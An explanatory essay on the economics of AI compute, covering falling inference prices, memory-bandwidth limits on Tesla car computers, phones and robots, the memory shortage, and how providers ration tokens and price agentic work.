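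Prices can fall because chips get cheaper, because sellers accept lower margins or because algorithms improve. To reduce the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Any company with the chips can sell access to such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They then removed a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs:

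- GPQA Diamond: 4.6 × 0.70 = 3.2× a year;
- mock AIME: 4.7 × 0.70 = 3.3× a year.

That leaves about 3× a year for algorithms. Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% growth in price-performance gives almost the same result (4.6 ÷ 1.49 = 3.1).

The agreement with the 3× for training is reassuring but partly a coincidence, since one figure is for training and the other for running finished models. The intervals are also wide, from about 1.5× to 7× for the science questions. The result holds only for buyers who keep switching to the best-value model. Among all open-weight models, including poor-value ones, the hardware-adjusted figure for the science questions is 0.85×, which means no gain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed.

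The average also combines very different rates for different levels of performance. The cost of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. A tenfold saving next year is therefore unlikely for a product that needs only modest ability and already gets it cheaply.

### Why Epoch AI's range was wider

Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions fell by 40× a year.

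The top of that range, roughly 900× a year, is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond falls, and its trend line runs through only four models, all released within seven months in 2024. The 40× figure also depends on how the trend line is fitted. The price of matching GPT-4's score fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, and those two prices alone give 27× a year.

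Gundlach and colleagues used many more models for each benchmark and started later, so they missed the steep price falls that may be typical when a product is new. They also counted all the tokens a model uses to complete the test, whereas Epoch AI compared the price of a single token. This difference matters for reasoning models, which use many tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts this criticism of the earlier work and puts the fall in cost at very roughly 5–10× a year. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, a score of about 27% took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the bill fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year.

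The newest estimate is a little higher. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell by 47% a quarter, or 13× a year. The annual decline was 7–10× for games and puzzles and 16–19× for mathematics. In one case, the cost of answering a science question at 75% accuracy fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

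Roodman and Bye also found that the price of reaching a given score falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first seller can briefly charge a premium, until competition removes it. The slowdown could explain much of the disagreement between the studies, since a sample full of newly reached scores will show steep falls. It also fits the rates that Gundlach and colleagues found, which were 31-fold for high scores and 1.7-fold for low ones.

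All these figures are the prices AI companies charge, which can differ from their costs. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss, which would make the technology look cheaper than it is. Benchmarks may also overstate how good cheap models are. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

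### Falling prices and rising bills

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record score rose by 3× to 18× a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. This is compatible with falling prices because those are for reaching a fixed score, while the record score kept rising.

Suppose the price of a token falls tenfold in a year, but setting a new record takes 100 times as many tokens. Running the new record-holder then costs ten times as much as running the old one did, while matching last year's record with the same number of tokens costs a tenth as much. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, points out that the cost of reaching a fixed score is defined only for models that can reach it. Price trends therefore start only after somebody has achieved an ability, usually at high cost, and can't be used to predict when the next ability will arrive.

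Some of the rise in benchmark scores thus comes from spending more to run the tests. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores rose with and without an adjustment for this cost. Among the best-value models, the odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond grew 3.7-fold a year without the adjustment and 2.0-fold with it. After a year, a score of 50% would rise to 79% in the first case and 66% in the second. On a logarithmic scale, rising cost accounts for about half the improvement.

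The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software. In the mathematics contest, models that cost ten cents to test matched the scores of one-dollar models from three months before. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helped most there, since it does not directly make each answer more expensive. But for the science questions, the best score below a fixed price had levelled off, even as the overall record kept rising.

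What customers pay depends on which of the two trends they follow. American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). Part of that drop came from businesses choosing cheaper models, as frontier models' share of use fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September.

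### The fixed budget with better algorithms

A buyer with a fixed budget gets 3.3 times as much computing after three years if hardware improves 49% a year. If algorithms also improve 3× a year, the buyer gains a further factor of 3³ = 27. Frontier developers gain the same 27-fold on top of their 125-fold growth in training compute:

| Over three years | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
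|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 3.3× | 27× | 89× |
| Frontier training | 125× | 27× | 3,375× |
| Frontier ÷ fixed budget | 38 | 1 | 38 |

The efficiency gain appears in both rows and cancels out of the ratio, so effective compute still grows 38 times as much at the frontier as on the fixed budget. But the gain matters a great deal to the product's users. A service that can spend one cent on an answer could, three years later, offer what would cost 89 cents today. With hardware improvements alone, it could offer only what would cost 3.3 cents today.

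The same factors appear in estimates for the whole industry. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI compute grew over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, raw computing capacity over 200%, and AI output adjusted for quality over 2,000%. These rates mean that spending multiplied by roughly 2.4 each year, capacity by 3 and output by 21, so output per unit of computing grew about sevenfold each year. The quality adjustment relies partly on the same kind of price data, so this isn't independent confirmation.

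The 89-fold figure is much less certain than the 3.3-fold figure. Gundlach and colleagues give an interval of 1.5× to 6.8× a year for the science questions, so the three-year gain on a fixed budget could be anywhere from 12-fold to about 1,000-fold.

The ratio of 38 also depends on both sides gaining equally from better algorithms. If the gain were 2× a year for a small developer and 3× for the frontier, the fixed budget's effective compute would grow only 26-fold and the ratio would rise to about 128. A product that uses a large developer's model avoids most of this disadvantage, because that developer can train even a small model with a lot of compute.

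## Cars, robots and phones: products with a fixed computer

Large developers can train small models very well, but a car, phone or robot still has to run the model on the computer inside it. The maker chooses that computer before the sale, and the owner usually keeps it for as long as the product lasts.

### What limits a computer inside a product

Every unit sold needs its own computer, which does nothing for most of the day. Adding $500 of computing to each of a million cars costs the maker $500 million.

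Power is a much tighter limit in a phone than in a car. An electric car's battery might hold 55 kilowatt-hours. Tesla designed its own car computer to use at most 100 watts, which adds up to 1 kilowatt-hour in ten hours of driving, or under 2% of the battery. A computer ten times as fast with the same efficiency would use 18%, which buyers would notice. The battery of an iPhone 15 Pro holds about 13 watt-hours, and a 100-watt computer would drain it in eight minutes. A phone also has no fan, so it slows down when it gets hot. Computing per watt improves by 30–40% a year, so the amount of computing that fits within these limits grows slowly.

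A car can't depend on a data centre for braking decisions. On a motorway it travels three metres in a tenth of a second, and a response over the network can easily take longer than that. In a tunnel, the response may not arrive at all.

A fixed computer also falls further behind new ones every year. The computer in a seven-year-old car is only as fast as it was when the car was sold. If speed per dollar grows 40% a year, a new computer at the same price is 10.5 times as fast. Only better software can improve what the old one does.

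### Why memory sets the speed

A chip writing an answer for one person can't produce tokens faster than it can read the model's active parameters from memory, so

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of parameters read per token

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read each second. The number of bytes it reads per token is the number of active parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight.

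The iPhone 15 Pro can read about 51.2 billion bytes (51.2 GB) a second. The language model that Apple introduced for it in 2024 has about 3 billion parameters, stored in an average of about 3.7 bits each:

- size of the parameters: 3 billion × 3.7 ÷ 8 = 1.39 GB;
- limit on speed: 51.2 ÷ 1.39 = 37 tokens per second.

Apple reported 30 tokens per second, about four fifths of the limit. The limit set by arithmetic is much higher. The model needs about 6 billion operations per token, and the phone's AI circuits have a peak speed of 35 trillion operations per second, enough for 5,800 tokens per second, so doubling their speed would hardly make the phone generate text faster.

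Reading a prompt is faster than generating text, because the chip can process many prompt tokens together each time it reads the parameters. Apple reported 0.6 milliseconds per prompt token, or about 1,700 tokens per second, on the same phone with the same model.

DeepSeek-V3 is a much larger model. At 4 bits each, its 37 billion active parameters take up 18.5 GB, so the iPhone could generate at most 2.8 tokens per second. The phone also couldn't hold the whole model, because all 671 billion parameters would need about 335 GB and the phone has 8 GB of memory, which the model would share with everything else.

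Software can raise the limit. In 2025 Apple described a version of its on-device model with 2 bits per parameter, which raises the limit on the same phone to 68 tokens per second. Another method uses a small, fast model to predict several tokens ahead. The main model checks all the predictions in one pass, so reading its parameters once can produce several tokens. The speedup depends on how often the predictions are right.

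### Tesla's successive computers

In October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, expected a car to cross the United States without human help by the end of 2017. Tesla sold the software in advance as an option called Full Self-Driving, or FSD.

The crossing did not happen, and Tesla soon replaced the computer. In a March 2019 post reproduced by Teslarati, Musk promised a free upgrade to everyone who had bought FSD. The new computer, Hardware 3, was supposed to be the only change the cars needed. According to 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026), Tesla said at the time that Hardware 3 was enough for full self-driving, and some owners paid $8,000 to $15,000 for FSD.

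Tesla said its Hardware 3 computer processed 2,300 camera frames a second, up from 110 for its predecessor, while power draw rose only from 57 to 72 watts. Most of this 21-fold gain came from replacing Nvidia's general-purpose chips with a chip Tesla designed for the task, a change a company can make only once.

| Computer | First in new cars | Speed | Memory bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
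| Hardware 2.5 | 2017 | 110 frames/s | – |
| Hardware 3 | Early 2019 | 2,300 frames/s; 144 trillion operations/s | 68 GB/s stated |
| Hardware 4 (AI4) | Early 2023 | No official figure | 224 GB/s |
| AI5 | No date for cars | 2,000–2,500 trillion operations/s planned | No official figure |

The AI5 speed comes from HardverFokusz.hu's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026), which puts volume production in 2027 at the earliest. If one AI5 replaces both chips of a Hardware 3 computer, speed will have grown 14- to 17-fold in eight years, or about 40% a year, close to the growth in data-centre chips' speed per dollar. Musk has claimed a much higher speed, up to 40 times that of AI4, but only for certain uses, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor* notes.

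Tesla does not plan to put AI5 in its cars yet. On its April 2026 earnings call, Musk said the chip would go into robots and data centres first, because AI4 could already make a car far safer than a human driver (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). An improved AI4 was due in mid-2027 with about 10% more speed and bandwidth. A car with that chip would compute about 10% faster than one built in early 2023, while frontier training compute would grow 625-fold in four years if it grew fivefold a year. Some new cars may already exceed that 10% gain, since ClubAlfa's *The HW3 ghost* reports that Tesla has quietly fitted a three-chip computer called AI4.5 to the 2026 Model Y.

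### What Tesla admitted about Hardware 3

Musk admitted in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace the Hardware 3 computers in the cars of people who had bought FSD. On the April 2026 call, he said Hardware 3 could not drive without supervision because it had only an eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth. For the kind of model Tesla uses, he said, "memory bandwidth is the choke point." Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) adds that the cameras in these cars, built from early 2019 to early 2023, are also inadequate.

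The explanation changed at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026. Musk said the design should have given Hardware 3 a third of AI4's bandwidth, and blamed the shortfall on a circuit that Tesla had licensed from another company. IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) calculates that an eighth of AI4's 224 GB/s is 28 GB/s, or about 40% of the 68 GB/s that Tesla stated in 2019. The fault affects about 4 million cars. ClubAlfa puts AI4's bandwidth at 384 GB/s, but that would make the intended ratio nearly six to one, which does not fit the three to one that Musk described.

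The memory limit shows how much this matters to a car. Suppose the driving model reads all its parameters 20 times a second and stores each in 8 bits. The largest model each computer could run is then:

- Hardware 3 with the fault: 28 ÷ 20 = 1.4 billion parameters;
- Hardware 3 as designed: 68 ÷ 20 = 3.4 billion;
- AI4: 224 ÷ 20 = 11.2 billion.

Hardware 3 is a poor example of slow hardware progress because the fault deprived owners of more than half of the bandwidth they had supposedly bought. But the fault is only part of the explanation. Tesla had previously said that self-driving needed more computing than it expected, and its 2016 computer had proved inadequate without any such fault.

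Tesla planned a distilled version of its FSD 14 software for Hardware 3 owners, a smaller model trained to imitate the larger one on AI4. A full upgrade is harder than in 2019 because mechanics must also replace the cameras, and Musk said Tesla would need small factories in major cities to do it efficiently. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company passed over a shareholder's question about free upgrades in October. In December Musk agreed that owners could transfer FSD to a new car and get a discount, but he gave no amount or date. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) mentions the threat of lawsuits.

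### Tesla's forecasts and the position in late 2026

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Drive across the US without human help by end of 2017 | Missed |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Missed |
| April 2026 | Robotaxis in about a dozen states by end of 2026 | Six metropolitan areas in October |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars, probably in the last quarter of 2026 | Postponed to the second quarter of 2027 |

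Even on the new date, Tesla plans to deliver less than it originally sold. Lambert (2026) explains in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that owners will be able to add their cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet, but the cars will drive unsupervised only where that fleet operates. Most of these zones cover small parts of their cities, and the robotaxis mostly keep to slow roads. In the San Francisco Bay Area, each robotaxi still has a safety driver. 快科技 reports that FSD 15, which Tesla began sending to customers on 21 November, requires the driver to watch the road at all times.

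Tesla's robotaxis drive without anyone at the wheel in some places, using the same AI4 computer as customers' cars, so the computer is good enough for some streets. In April, Musk and Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, gave reasons other than the computer for not allowing unsupervised driving elsewhere. They wanted to check each area for dangerous junctions, poor road markings and bad weather first. They also said the cars were too cautious. Some would not cross railway lines, and about a dozen waited in a turning lane behind a bus that could not move because another company's robotaxi had crashed into it.

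### Waymo, with more equipment per car

Waymo, a sister company of Google, can afford more hardware because it runs taxis. If the sensors and computers cost $50,000, a taxi that covers 300,000 miles in its life needs 17 cents a mile to pay for them. A private car that covers 120,000 miles would need 42 cents a mile, and it earns no fares. Waymo's cars carry lidar, which measures distances with lasers, as well as radar and many cameras. In 2021 Waymo's chief executive said a complete vehicle cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class.

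The equipment seems to have helped. In 2020 Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public near Phoenix, years before Tesla had one. Yet Waymo missed its forecasts by a wide margin. In 2018 it made agreements for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and 20,000 Jaguars, and expected to have all the Jaguars within about two years of the start of production. In August 2025 its commercial fleet had about 2,000 vehicles. These vehicles had detailed maps, kept to approved areas and could get advice from a person in a control room.

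Waymo's delay shows that self-driving can be slow to develop even when the car has a powerful computer. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, had a faultless ride in a Waymo car in about 2014 and thought the technology was nearly ready. In an October 2025 interview he called what followed a "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. A car with nobody watching needs many more nines than the one or two needed for a demonstration.

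Proving safety takes time as well. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car has fatal accidents at a rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is e^(−r × m). To be 95% confident that its rate is below 1.1 per 100 million miles, a company needs this chance to be at most 5% at that rate:

m = ln 20 ÷ (1.1 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 270 million miles without a fatal accident

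In principle, the count of miles starts again with each major change to the software. Tesla's customers had driven nearly 10 billion miles with FSD by April 2026, but with a person ready to take over. Tesla uses simulation to estimate what would have happened without the person's help. This gives useful evidence, but its accuracy depends on the simulator. Companies can also compare rates of minor accidents, which requires far fewer miles.

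Regulators have held up some launches. Musk said in April that it had taken an "immense amount of time" to get even supervised driving approved in Europe, where only the Netherlands then allowed it. California would require Tesla to share data with the state before removing its safety drivers, and Lambert says Tesla does not want to share it. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a year later.

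Rare events and limited computing partly overlap as explanations, because a larger model might handle strange situations better. Waymo researchers reported in 2025 that their driving models improved steadily with training compute. A car company can use more training compute without changing the car, but the car's computer limits how large a model it can run. Ten times the on-board computing might therefore have added a nine or two of reliability. No company has published accident rates for the same software at several model sizes, so the size of the gain is unknown.

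On-board computing is a good explanation for why Hardware 3 owners get less than AI4 owners, although the cameras differ too. It explains much less of the delay that both groups share, since AI4 owners still have to watch the road even though their computer has several times the memory bandwidth of Hardware 3.

### Apple's personalised Siri

In June 2024 Apple announced a more personal version of Siri, its voice assistant. It would use a person's messages, emails and calendar, interpret what was on the screen, and carry out tasks in apps. In March 2025 Apple said the new version would take longer than it had thought and that it expected to deliver it in the coming year.

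Apple's AI features needed 8 GB of memory, so the ordinary iPhone 15, which had 6 GB and was less than a year old, could not run them. The 3-billion-parameter model on the phone was suited to short jobs such as summarising a message. But Apple had planned from the start to send harder requests to a larger model in its own data centres, so the size of the phone's model did not have to limit Siri.

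Reliability seems to have been the main problem. Robby Walker, then a senior manager of Siri, reportedly told staff that the new features worked properly only two thirds to 80% of the time. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, later said that the first design worked but not well enough to release, and that Apple had moved to a second one. An assistant that sends messages and changes appointments must be more reliable than one that only answers questions. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the steps fail independently, a five-step task succeeds only 59% of the time.

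In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini. Earlier press reports put the version made for Apple at 1.2 trillion parameters, compared with 150 billion for the largest model Apple was then running in its data centres. At that size, it would be 8 times as large as the data-centre model and 400 times as large as the model on the phone.

Apple released Siri AI on 14 September 2026, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026). That was 27 months after the first announcement. *Gemini-Powered Siri* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the assistant uses five models built from Gemini and is not available in the European Union. In July, *iOS 27 preview* (Smith, 2026) described a test version as practical but plain. *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (Christoffel,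 2026) calls Siri AI a huge upgrade from the old Siri.

The phone's computer probably explains little of the delay. Amazon's Alexa assistant does nearly all its work in data centres, yet Amazon showed a version based on a large language model in September 2023 and did not begin releasing it until early 2025. Apple's use of a much larger outside model suggests that its own models were too weak, and perhaps that it had spent too little on training. If so, Apple itself was short of frontier compute. It could fix that by contracting to use another company's model, but a contract would not have fixed a slow phone, at least for features that have to work without a connection.

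### Robots: a small model on board, a large one on call

A robot has to move smoothly, correct its grip and avoid falling over, which requires new commands many times a second. Several developers therefore split the work between a small, fast model and a larger, slower one. Helix, which the robot company Figure introduced in February 2025, runs both on the robot. A 7-billion-parameter model interprets the scene and the instructions 7 to 9 times a second, and an 80-million-parameter model controls the upper body 200 times a second. Other robot models published around then were smaller, such as Physical Intelligence's π0, with about 3.3 billion parameters, and Nvidia's GR00T N1, with about 2.2 billion.

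DeepSeek-V3 has nearly 100 times as many total parameters as Helix's larger model and uses about five times as many per token. The difference per token is modest because robots have to hold their whole model in limited memory, which makes large mixtures of experts awkward. Developers rarely disclose the sizes of the best closed models, so the gap between those models and robot models may be larger.

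Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model, published in March 2025, ran mostly in a data centre, with a small part on the robot. The data-centre part took about 160 milliseconds to reply, or about 250 including the remaining steps. Each reply contained a series of actions, so the robot could keep moving between replies, receiving 50 commands a second. This works while the connection holds and nothing unexpected happens within a quarter of a second. A few months later the company released a version that runs entirely on the robot.

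Tesla plans to split the work in a similar way for its humanoid robot, Optimus. Musk said in April that Optimus must be able to do useful work even if it loses its connection. Grok, the model made by Musk's AI company xAI, would run in a data centre, where it would assign tasks, hold conversations and answer hard questions. Musk compared Grok to a manager and expected Optimus to work for several hours without its help. Such a robot's planning could improve as fast as the best cloud models, but its movements would improve only as fast as the models that fit on its built-in computer.

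Optimus's planned computer, AI5, is powerful for a machine that runs on a battery. Its 2,000 to 2,500 trillion operations per second would match an H100's speed with 8-bit numbers, about five years after the H100 came out. cnBeta's *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB* (2026) points out that the comparisons with Nvidia rest on Musk's expectations and that no independent tests exist. AI5 will use low-power memory, which is much slower than the memory in an H100. If a model filled AI5's 96 GB, reading every parameter ten times a second would require 960 GB/s of bandwidth, more than four times what AI4 has. Optimus will probably run models much smaller than its memory could hold, unless each step uses only a small part of a larger model.

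### The memory shortage

Cars, phones and robots mostly use low-power memory, known as LPDDR. AI data centres have begun to use it too, because it lets them run more servers on the same electricity. Manufacturers now prioritise server memory, which earns them more, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB*. Supply is so short that even Nvidia halved the LPDDR in each module of an upcoming server product, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) reported in June.

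Memory prices have risen steeply. One gigabyte of GDDR6, a faster type used in graphics cards and AI4, cost $2.85 on the open market in October 2025 and $12.34 some months later, according to Wccftech's *GDDR6 Memory Demand Surge Could Be Bad News For Sony’s PlayStation 5*. Notebookcheck quotes a PC memory buyer who saw a 64 GB kit go from $240 to nearly $500 in a month. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called the shortage a "hundred-year flood", and Musk agreed that he had never seen a bigger price jump in anything, according to TrendForce's *Musk Says Micron Is “Making Room” for Tesla* (2026).

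For Tesla the effect on products is clear:

- **AI4**, the current car chip, now costs about twice as much to make because of memory prices.
- **AI4.5**, for cars, will have 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB.
- **AI5**, for robots at first, will have 96 GB instead of 144 GB. Musk had announced 72 GB a day earlier.
- **AI6**, its successor, will have 144 GB instead of 216 GB.

Musk gave price as the reason for the AI4.5 cut, according to *메모리 너무 비싸"…테슬라, AI6 이어 AI4.5도 용량 25% 축소설* (박, 2026). For the robot chips, he gave both price and supply. He expects little loss of performance because bandwidth limits these chips more than capacity does, and Tesla kept the planned bandwidth of AI6. The memory limit supports that argument for models that read all their parameters at every step, but less so for mixtures of experts, which read only some of them each time. Micron, which sells memory and so has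 an interest in a high figure, has estimated that a humanoid robot may need about 200 GB by the end of the decade.

Robots are too few to have caused the shortage. 박 cites a forecast by the research firm Counterpoint that humanoid robots will need about 8,300 terabits of memory in 2026. That is about 1 million GB, the capacity of about 5,400 of the 192 GB modules that the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix makes for Nvidia's servers.

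The evidence for phones is weaker. Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra, released in 2026, has 12 or 16 GB of memory, the same as the company's top phone in 2020. Higher memory prices make it harder for phone makers to add more, but the lack of growth began long before the shortage. Phone makers may have seen little reason to pay for more memory until people wanted to run language models on their phones.

Frontier investment is therefore slowing the growth of compute in at least some products, most clearly Tesla's. If speed per dollar normally grows 40% a year, a doubling in the cost of a car computer cancels about two years of progress. Memory per dollar has grown only 8% or 9% a year over the long run, so a fourfold price rise, if it lasted, would cancel about 17 years of progress. The rise may well be temporary, because high prices encourage manufacturers to build factories, but factories take years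 to complete. A car or robot designed during the shortage will keep its smaller memory after prices fall.

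## Products served from data centres

A company that serves its model from a data centre can move every customer to better chips without replacing their devices, because a customer's phone only has to send the question and display the answer. The same chips can also serve other customers between one customer's questions, whereas the computer in a parked car sits idle.

Sharing also gets round the memory limit that slows down a phone, because data-centre chips can read a model's parameters once and write a token for each of several hundred people. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the numbers for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 GB, and the rack can read 576,000 GB a second, so one reading takes 0.87 milliseconds. Suppose B people each send 8,000 tokens and receive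 1,000. The rack then needs about

- 1.5 × B milliseconds for arithmetic;
- 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds for reading memory.

The rack can do both at once, so the batch takes whichever time is longer. With 100 users, that is 919 milliseconds, or 9.2 milliseconds per answer. With about 870 users, the two times are equal, and each answer takes 1.5 milliseconds of the rack's time. Adding more users doesn't reduce the time per answer any further, and it slows down everyone's text.

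Part of the reading time grows with B because the chips must store and read a separate conversation for each user. Long conversations therefore weaken the advantage. If each person sends 25,000 tokens, the saving stops at about 130 users. Real racks also fall short of these ideal figures. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs and found that chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth. Accounting for this cut a rack's estimated output by more than a third, to 400,000 tokens a second.

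A provider can also choose smaller batches, which generate each user's text faster but at a higher cost per token. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates the best available combinations of speed and cost for popular models.

### What one answer may cost

However efficiently the chips work, somebody has to pay for them. A service that wants to cover its costs can spend on each answer

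compute budget per answer = revenue per user × share spent on inference ÷ answers per user

Dividing this budget by the price of a token gives the number of tokens the answer can use.

In May 2026 Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a stronger model, cost $30. If a service spends half its revenue on inference, it can spend half a cent per answer on a free user who brings in $1 a month from advertising and asks 100 questions, and 2 cents per answer on a subscriber who pays $20 and asks 500. If a business will spend a tenth as much on computing as it would on wages, it can spend $12 on a job that would take a software engineer an hour and cost $120 in wages.

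| Customer | Compute budget | Output tokens from Kimi K2.6 | Output tokens from GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free user | 0.5 cents per answer | 1,250 | 167 |
| Subscriber | 2 cents per answer | 5,000 | 667 |
| Business | $12 per task | 3 million | 400,000 |

The prices are real, but the revenue and usage figures are illustrative. Doubling or halving them would not change the pattern, because the business task's budget is 2,400 times the free user's. The free user's budget would buy about 125 words from GPT-5.5, with nothing left for working through the problem before answering.

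OpenAI can give the free user more words than this from its own model, because the $30 includes its profit. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, sells at close to cost. If that guess is right, OpenAI's model could write the free user about 250 words.

The table leaves out the cost of reading the user's input, which can be more than half the total. For a typical coding request, Epoch AI assumes 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, with a discount on four fifths of the input because the model has processed it before. Its figures imply that a request costs 1.2 cents with Kimi K2.6, including 0.4 cents for the output, and 6 cents with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The $12 for the business task would cover 1,000 such requests to Kimi or 200 to Claude, while the half cent for the free user wouldn't cover a single request to either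 model.

### How companies ration

Companies usually stay within the budget by giving most people a smaller model than their flagship. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, free users of ChatGPT could send it ten messages every five hours. After that, a "mini" version answered.

GPT-5 also came with a router, a program that sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model. A router can save money by keeping easy questions away from the expensive model, but it can also raise costs by sending more questions to it. Before the launch, people had to select a reasoning model themselves, and few did. A few days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used reasoning on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of $20 subscribers from 7% to 24%. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped routing free users automatically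 and gave them the fast model unless they asked for the reasoning model.

Subscriptions need limits because a few heavy users can use up the computing power that everyone else's fees pay for. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200 plan because people used it more than the company had expected. Anthropic introduced weekly limits that August and mentioned a customer on a $200 plan who had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its models. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic cut quotas at busy hours and rewarded customers for working at other times. A provider needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so answering requests at quiet times costs it very little extra.

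A company can also withdraw a model. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price of its standard model, GPT-4o. At first only subscribers to the $200 plan could use it because, Altman said, the company had run out of GPUs. Within seven weeks OpenAI announced that it would stop selling GPT-4.5 to software developers, and it did so in July, though it kept the model in ChatGPT for some paying subscribers. It recommended that developers use GPT-4.1, which cost $8 per million output tokens and which OpenAI said performed as well or better on many tasks. GPT-4.5 was one of the largest models anyone had trained, but it was available to developers for less than five months because a much cheaper model was good enough for most of what they wanted.

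Rationing makes it harder to judge progress by trying a product. Someone who reads about a model's record score and then opens the free version of the service may well be using a different model, or the same model with much less computing time for each answer.

### Buying performance with tokens

A reasoning model performs better by generating extra tokens, and each token of working costs about as much to generate as a token of the answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before a 500-token answer generates 21 times as many tokens as one that writes only the answer.

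An agent is a model that a program runs repeatedly, letting it search, edit files or run code between runs. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, an article for Nvidia, Koparkar (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, showing that agentic work uses 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request.

Much of this comes from reading the same text again. Whatever the agent has written or found so far becomes input to its next step. If it starts with a tokens and each step adds k more, then over n steps it reads

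a × n + k × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

tokens in total. An agent that starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 1,000 in each of 50 steps reads about 1.5 million tokens, although its file never grows beyond 55,000. Providers avoid most of the repeated arithmetic by storing the results of earlier steps, but the stored results take up memory. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis describes the consequences for a data centre, which has to send each conversation back to the chips that hold its stored results and move some of those results out to slower memory when the fast memory is full.

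All these tokens cost money, and a test may allow far more spending per task than a product can.

### Do longer tasks cost more per hour?

METR, an AI evaluation group, measures agents by their time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on software tasks that take skilled people two hours. The horizon of the best models has grown exponentially for years, and people often extrapolate this trend to predict when AI will do a day's or a month's work.

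Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) what those tasks cost to run. By Ord's figures, models had grown 4,000-fold in parameters over seven years and used about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. If the cost of a task grows in proportion to its length, agents are as competitive with people on long tasks as on short ones. If cost grows faster than length, the best agents show what is possible rather than what is practical, as Ord says Formula 1 cars do.

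Ord could not settle this from METR's total spending, because METR runs each model until its performance stops improving, and often well beyond that point. Ord instead used a METR chart that shows the horizon each model reaches as its budget per task rises. Dividing the budget by the horizon gives an hourly cost. On a chart with logarithmic axes, points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line of slope 1, so a model's hourly cost is lowest where such a line just touches its curve. Beyond that point returns diminish, and eventually a 10% larger budget extends the horizon by only 1%.

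| Model | Cheaper operating point | Near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour | $13 an hour |
| GPT-5 | $13 an hour, for 45-minute tasks | $120 an hour, for 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 an hour | $350 an hour, for 1.5-hour tasks |

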